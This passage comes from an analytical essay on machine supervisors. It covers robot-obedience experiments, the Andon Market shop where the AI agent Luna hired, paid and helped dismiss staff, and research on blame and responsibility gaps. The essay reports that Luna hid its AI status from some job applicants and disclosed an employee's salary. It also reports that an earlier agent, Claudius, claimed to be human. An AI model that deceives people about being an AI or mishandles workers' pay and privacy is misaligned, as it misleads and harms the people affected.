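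Another 24 participants did the same work with a human co-leader in place of the robot. The co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio generated the schedule. These participants felt more liked, understood and respected by their co-leader than those who worked with the robot. When participants could choose their own tasks, those with the robot took on about 12% more work than the program would have assigned them, while those with the human co-leader took on about 11% less. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and more so when they work with a robot, but distrust of the robot would produce the same pattern.

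The program ordered the tasks and told everyone when to start, no matter who had assigned them, so participants took instructions from a machine in every round. Their preference concerns only who assigned the tasks. The robot never measured them against a standard and could not reward or punish them. They also shared its goal of finishing quickly, whereas workers and employers often disagree about how fast is reasonable. The researchers point out that their participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their jobs to a robot, and that each session lasted only 90 minutes. A worker might gladly let a robot plan her tasks but object if it appraised her or docked her pay.

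### Orders to carry on with a dull task

Obedience experiments remove the shared goal by asking people to continue a task they would rather stop. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba adapted the 1960s experiments in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram pressed volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks. The team replaced the shocks with the boring task of changing computer file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. Volunteers believed the files would help train a machine-learning system. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and nobody told the volunteers how many batches there would be.

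The researchers told each volunteer three times that they were free to leave. But when a volunteer tried to stop, the experimenter answered with four prods, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue". The session ended early only if the volunteer still refused. For half the volunteers, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the rest, it was a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

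Under the man, 86% of volunteers worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under the Nao robot. Young and Cormier, writing for the World Economic Forum, say they had expected people to ignore the robot. Instead, volunteers argued with it and proposed compromises, but many kept working. Some said afterwards that they had continued even though they thought the robot might be broken.

The participants may not have regarded the robot as the real source of the orders. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, an operator in the next room controlled the Nao's speech and gestures, and a light on its chest blinked to cover the delay while the operator chose a reply. The researchers also noted that people might attribute the robot's authority to a person. Someone who keeps renaming files because a university wants the data is obeying the university,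 with the robot only passing on its orders.

Later experiments support this interpretation. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, tried different machines and found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from whether it seemed to act on its own. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of volunteers to the end, and a computer server with lights and sounds kept 50%, slightly more than the humanoid Nao did. They suggest that obedience depends more on how much authority people think the robot has. But the groups were small, with only 32 people in one of the experiments, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of appearance.

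In Poland, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Pepper, a robot about twice as tall as a Nao. They found that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human experimenter, a gap of 12 percentage points compared with 40 in the Manitoba study. Pepper's size may explain the smaller gap, although the Manitoba comparisons give little support for this. People may also have grown more used to talking machines since then.

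The Polish team also measured how much work people did. SWPS University reports that participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. They averaged 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. These averages are hard to reconcile, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few people who almost stopped working could have raised the average time, so the number of files is probably the better measure. Participants renamed 37% fewer files under the robot, a much larger gap than the one in obedience. Someone who kept working, but slowly, would still count as obedient in this experiment.

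Training in a hierarchy does not seem to close the gap between obedience to humans and obedience to robots. Haring and colleagues (2021) asked military cadets to search blurry radar images for hostile targets, with a human or robot coach who urged them on when they wanted to stop. Once urged, cadets continued for about 28 minutes with the human and roughly 8 to 11 minutes with a robot. Civilians showed a similar difference. The cadets were used to obeying orders, but they had no reason to see a robot as a superior.

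### Harmful orders and punishment

Milgram tested whether people would obey an order to hurt someone. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated the test with a robot giving the orders. Twenty people were told by a professor, and twenty by a robot, to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, researchers are now allowed to repeat the experiment only up to a supposed 150 volts, or ten buttons. Some of the same Polish researchers also ran the file-renaming experiment, but that was a separate study, and the 63% and 75% figures are not from the shock experiment.

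About 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons, whether a robot or a professor gave the orders. It seems odd that a robot should match a human when the order is to hurt someone but fall short when the order is to rename files. One reason may be that nearly everyone obeyed, which left little room for a difference to appear. Two more refusals in a group of twenty would have changed its rate by ten percentage points. Pressing ten buttons also takes much less persistence than 80 minutes of clerical work, and some participants may have doubted that a university would really let them injure someone. The experiment is better evidence that people may obey a harmful order from a robot than that robots and humans have equal authority.

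People may also obey a robot whose authority nobody has explained. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams report a field study in which a robot guarded a building's exit and gave instructions to passersby. About 60% complied. They found the robot less aggressive than the others did, so a harsher manner probably did not make people more likely to obey. But people who had already decided to comply may have judged the robot more kindly.

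The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes a study of 58 young adults in which participants did better on the Stroop test under a "mean" robot than under a "nice" one. In the test, people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore what the word spells, so the correct answer for "green" in red ink is "red". A threatening presence may have sharpened the participants' attention. But the test lasts minutes and measures concentration, and employees who have to work under an unpleasant boss for a year can slow down, complain or leave.

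Punishment comes closer to what a supervisor does. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Himavath Jois and Alan Wagner (2021) had people sort coloured chips under time pressure and penalised their mistakes. Some were ordered to stop sorting for a fixed time, while a robotic exoskeleton physically prevented others from sorting. People complied less often with penalties from the robot than with penalties from a human, so they were apparently less willing to grant a robot the right to discipline them. They also made more mistakes when the robot threatened to punish them.

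### What the laboratory leaves out

The gap between human and robot authority was widest when people had to keep up a tedious effort, and it disappeared in the shock experiment, where each act took a moment. The task can't explain everything, because the two file-renaming studies differ too much from each other. A human experimenter in the same room may also exert a pressure that a face on a screen does not. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) compared a virtual character on a screen with a human instructor on a video call. Each asked people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% did all of them, and the character was as effective as the human. If physical presence matters, a scanner may be at less of a disadvantage in a warehouse where the manager seldom appears and mostly sends messages.

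The institution behind the robot probably matters even more at work. The university behind the Nao had promised volunteers they could leave, whereas the employer behind a warehouse scanner pays the picker and can dismiss her. Laboratory figures may therefore underestimate how many workers would obey a machine. They may also overestimate it, because people who volunteer for an experiment usually want to be helpful and know it will soon be over. They may tolerate an order for 80 minutes but find it unbearable every day.

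The older results are harder to apply because hidden operators controlled what the robots said. In the depot and file-renaming experiments, a person supplied the robot's side of the conversation, so volunteers dealt with something more capable than the robots of the time. Of the students who worked with a robot Chip, 21.5% suspected that it was not autonomous, though excluding them did not change the pattern of results. Software can now hold such conversations without an operator, so the experimental situation is more realistic than it was. But this software has also changed what people expect of a machine, and volunteers who argued with a Nao in 2013 might react quite differently today.

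Workers can also learn a system's weaknesses over time, as Amazon's pickers did when they found a way to avoid bad routes. A volunteer has little chance to do this in a single session with a new robot. Trust may change too, as people see how often the machine is right.

Whether people accept a robot's authority as legitimate is the least studied of these questions. The closest evidence is that the MIT participants wanted to let the robot assign tasks, but they were working on a cooperative puzzle in which nobody stood to lose anything. A better test would give workers an order they could ignore without anyone finding out. Workers who obey only because a manager reads the log would probably ignore it, while those who accept the machine's right to direct them would be more likely to follow it. The test would also have to include a penalty and ask workers whether they thought the machine was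 entitled to impose it.

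## An AI system as manager: the Andon Market shop

An AI agent called Luna had hired three employees at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, by the summer of 2026 and then recommended dismissing one of them. The volunteers in the obedience experiments, by contrast, could not lose a job by defying the robot.

The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. They gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *The AI store manager fired its first human*, in The Next Web, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and commissioned a mural. The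 shop opened on 1 April and sells books, candles, prints and branded goods. To buy something, customers talk to Luna on a corded telephone.

Luna has never had complete control. Andon Labs signed the lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The company also legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. It added "For now" to its promise, quoted in Fortune (2026), that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

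Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, but reports disagree about which one recommended the dismissal. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces Andon Labs' post of 14 August, in which the company says Luna "was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time". The company's statement is the better evidence. Andon Labs has since changed the model. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows the shop's iPad naming Claude Fable 5.2. "Luna" is therefore more like a job title that successive models have held, and differences in its conduct over the year may come from differences between models.

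### Luna and the six functions of supervision

Luna first had to hire the people it would supervise. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed candidates by phone or with its camera off, and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless a candidate asked. The Next Web quotes Luna as saying that mentioning this in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That gives the shop a reason not to disclose it, but the applicants who would be deterred are the ones who most need to know that the manager is an AI.

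Luna also set the pay, and SUCCESS reports that the women earned $2 an hour less than the man. There were too few employees to establish a pattern, and there may have been an innocent reason for the difference, such as experience, but an employer should be able to give that reason.

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It also scheduled too few people for busy weekends and changed the schedule only after discussing it with the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

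Later, Luna caused trouble by agreeing to everything. Andon Labs studied four months of AI management at the shop and at its café in Stockholm, which is managed by an agent called Mona. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the two agents approved all 26 requests for leave. Some requests came so late that the shop had no staff and had to close. Luna also let an employee work seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law and left Andon Labs, as the employer, with the legal risk. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a post on LobsterBlog, which is apparently written by an AI agent, adds that the employee was saving for a car and quotes Luna's later comment: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." The comment is apt, though it may not describe how Luna reached the decision.

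Luna gives instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It assigns tasks, responds to sales figures and asks for photographs of the shop, and it has often messaged staff late at night and at weekends. Employees do not always obey. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the employee whom Andon Labs later dismissed asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time the employee said they were going to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

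Missing instructions also caused trouble. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June, when Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not sell them any because nobody had authorised the employee to take cash, card or online payments. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. A human manager would normally tell staff how to take payment before leaving the shop.

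Luna used the shop's security cameras to monitor the staff. SUCCESS reports that Luna noticed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour and responded by updating the staff handbook. Yet it missed or ignored much more important things. The employee who was eventually dismissed arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recorded only six of these late arrivals. A simple time clock would have recorded them all. Amazon's scanners also monitor workers much more thoroughly than Luna did, though they have no understanding of the people who hold them.

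Luna had written a rule on lateness in the handbook, but it did not compare the six attendance entries with that rule until Andon Labs told it to look.

The agents rarely disciplined staff. In its first study, Andon Labs counted 27 late arrivals across the shop and the café, and the agents responded with phrases like "no worries" and never gave a warning. Luna was just as generous with rewards. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a Slack channel that all the staff could read. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the New York Times that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had.

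Leniency harms people too, though less obviously than harshness does. Colleagues who arrive on time get nothing for it, and a customer who finds the door locked at opening time may not come back.

The last function is answering for the result. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described its board of advisers at Andon Labs but claimed that the shop's success or failure "is on me". The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to TIME figures repeated by NDTV. Entrepreneur probably confused the money left with the money lost when it reported that Luna was "down $62,000". Luna estimated that the shop had to take in about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is half of that.

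Luna faced no consequences for any of this, as one would expect from the main argument against machine supervisors. It said it accepted responsibility, but Andon Labs lost the money and kept Luna in charge.

### The dismissal, step by step

Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under the handbook, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. The handbook was later missing from the material Luna was working from. Andon Labs told The Decoder that this is typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge for months and at acting without a prompt.

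The employee kept arriving late, once by 68 minutes on a shift when nobody else was there to open the shop. After months of this, Andon Labs staff intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

Luna found the rule but recommended only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. A researcher then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna checked the full history and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with two weeks to improve.

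People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised doing it in a conversation, which meant that a human would do it.

The accounts conflict on what happened before the dismissal. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training from Luna. This is hard to reconcile with the 11 late arrivals that Luna let pass without a record, or with a first study that found no warnings. Perhaps the warnings came after the study period, or came from people at Andon Labs. Dismissal after clear warnings is fairer than dismissal under a rule the manager has never applied, because an employee who has heard "no worries" for months has some reason to think that lateness is acceptable.

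It is also debatable who decided on the dismissal. Barmann writes that the people who started the project seemed to lead Luna to it. LobsterBlog goes further and claims that Luna complied once the manager made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Andon Labs has been fairly open about its part. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company calling the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

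Telling Luna to look for the handbook and mentioning the earlier warnings restored information it should have had. A personnel department might remind a human manager of such things. Asking whether the employee was still a good fit is more suspect, since managers seldom ask that about someone they hope to keep. But Luna resisted the hint in its first answer, and its second still included a way for the employee to stay. The reasoning in the final recommendation was probably Luna's, in that the model weighed the record and drew a conclusion from it, but Luna did not decide to open or close the case. California's SB 947 would require some human involvement in such a dismissal anyway.

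### The same case before other models

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. A user on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire anyone, so the company tested it too. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Critics had often called this model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its users, and a sycophantic manager might well avoid unpleasant decisions.

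The post of 14 August claimed that "most models would have done the same". Four out of seven is a narrow majority, and three runs per model are too few to measure a tendency with any precision. The replays probably included the researchers' prompts, since they were replays of the same case. If so, they also cannot show whether any model would have noticed the lateness and acted without being asked, which Luna failed to do.

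The spread between models should trouble employers. The employee's record was identical in every run, so whether the AI recommended dismissal depended on which company's software was in use. Human managers also differ, but a software update may change the strictness of every AI manager an employer has overnight, without anyone having decided that it should.

Petersson told The Next Web's source that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and that the experiment did not show an AI to be more ruthless. Barmann, however, quotes him as worried about the future, because "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals." These views are compatible if the first is about Luna and the second about its successors. The replays only weakly support the second view, because a model that recommends dismissal after 17 late arrivals and a written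 warning may just be applying the rule correctly. A better test of ruthlessness would be a case in which the rule requires dismissal but a decent manager would not dismiss the employee, such as lateness caused by a sick child.

The leading candidate to replace the employee had missed the first interview and had often changed jobs, but Luna took the job changes as a sign of broad experience. All 21 replays recommended hiring this person. 18 of them proposed checking references first, but only after Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee. When Luna could not reach any of the referees, it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them without a reference, as did 17 of the replays. Andon Labs finally insisted on at least one reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

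### Who supervised whom

Rivera told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgets things. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". Luna's failure to make money troubled him more than the dismissal did.

The employees did not supervise Luna. They reminded it of things and worked around it, as people do with a disorganised human boss, but they could not set its goals, discipline it or overrule it. The employee who bought the snacks disobeyed Luna but had no authority over it.

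Andon Labs had that authority. It set the goal, read the Slack messages, approved large purchases, reopened the matter of the lateness and could replace the model. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, calls Andon Labs "the Board" and describes Luna turning to it when it meets a constraint. Most of Luna's dozens of daily decisions may happen without human input, as the post states, but a company's board does not normally read its chief executive's messages to the shop staff, so Luna's position was closer to that of a shift manager on probation.

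Counting decisions is misleading because one dismissal matters more than a hundred orders for greeting cards. Luna seems to have chosen the staff and set their pay largely by itself, which The Next Web overlooks when it argues that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. Andon Labs' guarantees protect the staff, but not an applicant whom Luna rejected after a ten-minute call and who may not have known that the interviewer was a machine.

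Luna performed much of the first two functions for the staff and parts of the next three. It could only recommend a dismissal, but that does not disqualify it as a supervisor, since human warehouse supervisors often only recommend dismissals too. However, a human supervisor would be expected to notice that a recommendation was due.

### How far the case can be generalised

Such forgetfulness may be easier to fix than poor judgement. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. In the second phase, it provided better tools, a newer model and another agent as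 chief executive. The Next Web reports that revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but that Anthropic still found the agents naive about contracts and impostors.

At the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026) relays that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". The main finding about leniency also held at the café, which is in a different country from the shop, but the same company designed both experiments.

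Petersson expects AI systems to become employers. He told TIME that they will create a lot of economic value but "will be bottlenecked by physical labour", so they will need to hire people. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders say they believe this will happen regardless, and they would rather be first while monitoring every interaction. Their forecast may be right, but the shop is weak evidence for it. The shop loses money and needs its owners to correct the rota, so other firms have little reason to copy it, and Petersson told the New York Times that companies should not give an AI full control.

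The shop is also too small and too well known to show how people would fare under such a manager elsewhere. Its few employees know that they are part of an experiment, and reporters keep visiting them. There is no comparable shop with a human manager, so the losses may be due as much to the rent and the odd choice of goods as to Luna. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, links the losses to the dismissal in its title, although the shop had already lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Most of what is known about the dismissal comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann considers the shop mainly a marketing tool. The company has published plenty that makes Luna look foolish, which is some evidence of its honesty, but such stories also attract readers.

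The most serious doubt is whether other employers would have people review the agent's recommendations and guarantee the staff's pay, as Andon Labs says it does. The Next Web argues that an ordinary company will not. Andon Labs is in the business of studying failure and can tolerate a shop opening late for months. Its staff can also monitor its agents closely. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on its vending machines, the company noted that its network was small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand.

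A chain with 300 shops could not do this. It would probably connect the agent to a time clock and send it the attendance rule every morning, which would remove most of the leniency that Rivera noticed. The agent would then issue a warning on the day of a third late arrival and recommend dismissal as soon as the rule allowed. That recommendation would go to a regional manager who had never met the employee and had forty other recommendations to approve.

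## Who is blamed when a robot errs, and who should be

If one of those forty recommendations led to an unfair dismissal, the employee might blame the regional manager who approved it, the agent that wrote it or the company that sold the agent. Psychologists have studied whom people tend to blame when a machine is involved, and philosophers have asked whether a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

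### How people divide the blame

People blame a robot much more if they believe it acts on its own. In an experiment published in 2019, Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan of North Carolina State University had 164 people read about tasks at which a person and a robot had failed together, and divide the blame among the person, the robot and the environment. Non-autonomous robots received almost as little blame as the environment, while autonomous ones received almost as much as the person, according to the abstract reproduced in Shipman's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*. Shipman overstates the result by writing that participants "usually blamed the robot" if it was autonomous, since people still received the most blame overall.

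The experiment used 18 stories about hospitals, the military and factories or warehouses. In *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox*, Wells quotes Gillan as saying that the setting made little difference. In one story, a warehouse robot "acting without human assistance" brings the wrong parts to an inspection station and delays a shipment until Monday. The employee at the station realises that the robot "had been incorrectly stocked earlier that day". Wells presents this robot as clearly to blame, but it delivered what it was carrying, and the passage she quotes leaves out who loaded it, which an investigator would want to know before blaming anyone.

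People who work near a robot may also blame each other for its behaviour. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, cite a field study of a hospital delivery robot. When the robot did something nurses couldn't explain, they blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

A robot that explains itself might keep people from blaming one another for its errors. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame*, varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its unexpected behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less to themselves and to other participants. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, autonomy had this effect even when the robot's autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. When the robot explained itself, people blamed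 the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. Explanations may be less useful for deciding who is at fault. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), an AI system's ability to explain itself did not on its own increase blame for the system, its developer or its user.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants who read about driving mistakes that ended in crashes blamed machine drivers more than human ones. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants generally blamed a robot somewhat less than a human, and blamed a company about as much as a human. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants mainly blamed whichever of the two had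 violated a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. So people may give more weight to what an agent did than to whether it is a human or a machine, at least when the story makes clear who did wrong.

Blame also shifts among the people around a machine as it takes over more of the work. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports whom survey respondents held responsible for harm to a patient. When the surgeon made all the decisions, 48.9% chose the surgeon. When a robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4% chose the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, opinion split between the surgeon (39.5%), the manufacturer (25.1%) and the hospital (21.3%). Oddly, the surgeon came first again in this last case, perhaps because respondents thought that a surgeon is in charge of the patient whatever the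 machine does. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found a simpler pattern with autonomous cars and robot soldiers. The less a driver or human soldier had to do with the harm, the more people blamed manufacturers and technology executives.

A machine's rank also has some effect on who is blamed. Students in the depot experiment blamed the robot Chip most when it had the title of supervisor. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played an air-traffic game with software teammates of different ranks. The findings suggest that people accept more of the blame for a failure when the teammate looks human and ranks below them.

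A person who carries out a machine's order may still be blamed for the result. In one scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the person more than the AI. When the roles were reversed, they blamed the AI more. A warehouse picker who chooses a dangerous shortcut to meet a target set by software can therefore expect her colleagues to blame her more than the software.

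### Taking the blame for a machine

Many mistakes at work have no obvious culprit. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 people, of how responsibility is assigned in such cases. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as approving loans its clients could not repay. The first member was a human, the second was either a human or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they assigned the first member at least 7 points more when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a human.

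This was true even when participants imagined being the first member. In the study on unaffordable loans, they gave themselves 58.85 points alongside an AI and 48.49 alongside a colleague. The researchers had expected this, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. They attribute the effect partly to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to decide. In the second study, that belief accounted for a little under half of the effect.

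Real employees may be less willing to accept blame than the participants were, because accepting it in an imaginary job has no consequences, while a real loan officer could lose her job. Hsiung and colleagues cite an experiment in which a person and a machine jointly steered a ball in a computer game. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won. The scale in the bank studies also offered only two candidates for blame, so participants could not blame the bank for pairing an employee with an unreliable system.

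In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to assign fault for harms involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a firm's data. The jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

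One participant first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Once the AI could no longer be blamed, the same participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". It happened in 73% of the answers that had originally blamed the AI, assuming the company should have taken over the AI's whole share. But everyone's share tends to rise when one party drops out, and allowing for a proportional increase lowers the figure to 27%. The answers were few and came from people who never discussed the case with other jurors, but they suggest that telling people not to blame the machine does not reliably make them blame the company behind it.

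UNC's *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes an argument by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his co-authors that blaming a robot could shield the people and companies responsible for programming and directing it. Gillan also asked whether employers would want robots that made it harder to hold human employees accountable.

### The responsibility gap

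Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whether anyone deserves it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. He was concerned with machines that continue to learn while in use, so that their behaviour depends on their experience as well as on what their makers wrote. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
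2. The maker and the user of a learning machine lack this control and foresight over some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns over thousands of trips that cutting a particular corner saves time, and one evening it hits a picker there. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this, and nobody could have found one by reading the original program. The technician who failed to update the map was plainly responsible for the earlier accident, but nobody is as plainly responsible for this one.

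The first premise is close to common sense. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* also lists causal control over an outcome among the necessary conditions for responsibility, along with a duty regarding the outcome and the capacity to be held responsible. But the premise is ambiguous about what a person must foresee. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible because she could foresee that kind of accident, even though she did not foresee which child would step into the road. Similarly, an employer that lets a robot learn its own routes among people can foresee that the robot may learn a dangerous one. Matthias's argument works only if people must foresee the particular act, and ordinary judgements of negligence do not require that.

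Nyholm sees people as the supervisors of automated machines. On this view, the people who decide to use a machine, watch over it and can stop it have enough control to be responsible for what it does, even if they could not have predicted each movement. Ordinary opinion seems to agree. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than they blamed its owner.

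This reply succeeds whenever someone was careless in deploying or supervising the robot, but it is less convincing if everyone took care. If the integrator tested the robot for months, the employer limited its speed and the shift manager checked its routes every day, it would be strange to blame any of them for a decision that was reasonable when they made it. A critic of Matthias could say that such a collision is an accident, like a branch falling on a careful driver. That seems right for the collision, but less so if a scheduling program learns to give women fewer hours. A worker who loses hours for that reason has suffered discrimination, and she can reasonably want to know who discriminated against her. So a gap remains, although much smaller than the one Matthias described.

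Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accept that there is a problem but deny that it is a single one. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to the people affected why the machine acted as it did.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot give citizens such an explanation.
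- In a gap in active responsibility, engineers and managers do not recognise their duty to prevent harm in the first place.

These gaps need different remedies. Even if nobody turns out to be culpable, an employer can keep records that let it explain to the injured picker why the robot took the route it did, and it can train its engineers to look for dangerous shortcuts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing both the machine and the organisation for "meaningful human control", in which the machine responds to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person understands both the machine and her own responsibility for it. They object that Matthias's first premise treats "responsibility" as one thing, and this objection succeeds to the extent that three of the four gaps can be closed without finding anyone to blame. It does not refute any of his premises as applied to culpability.

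Daniel Tigard goes furthest in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that people can extend to new kinds of technology. They can ask for reasons, demand changes and impose restrictions, and some of these responses make sense even when aimed at a machine. His argument challenges the third premise, at least for the less demanding kinds of responsibility, and the assumption that every kind requires the same degree of control.

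Tigard is probably right that people will find some way to respond to almost any harm, but their response may not be fair. The mock jurors had no trouble dividing the fault once the AI was no longer among the parties sharing it, and some did so by blaming the victim.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

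Elish examines the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the command to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid less attention to how the system had made those errors likely.

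Elish and Matthias can both be right, because he asks who deserves blame and she asks who receives it. If nobody deserves blame, people may still blame whoever was nearest. *Hiding Behind Machines*, citing earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang, warns that operators may become scapegoats for technical failures because people still focus on human responsibility where human control has declined.

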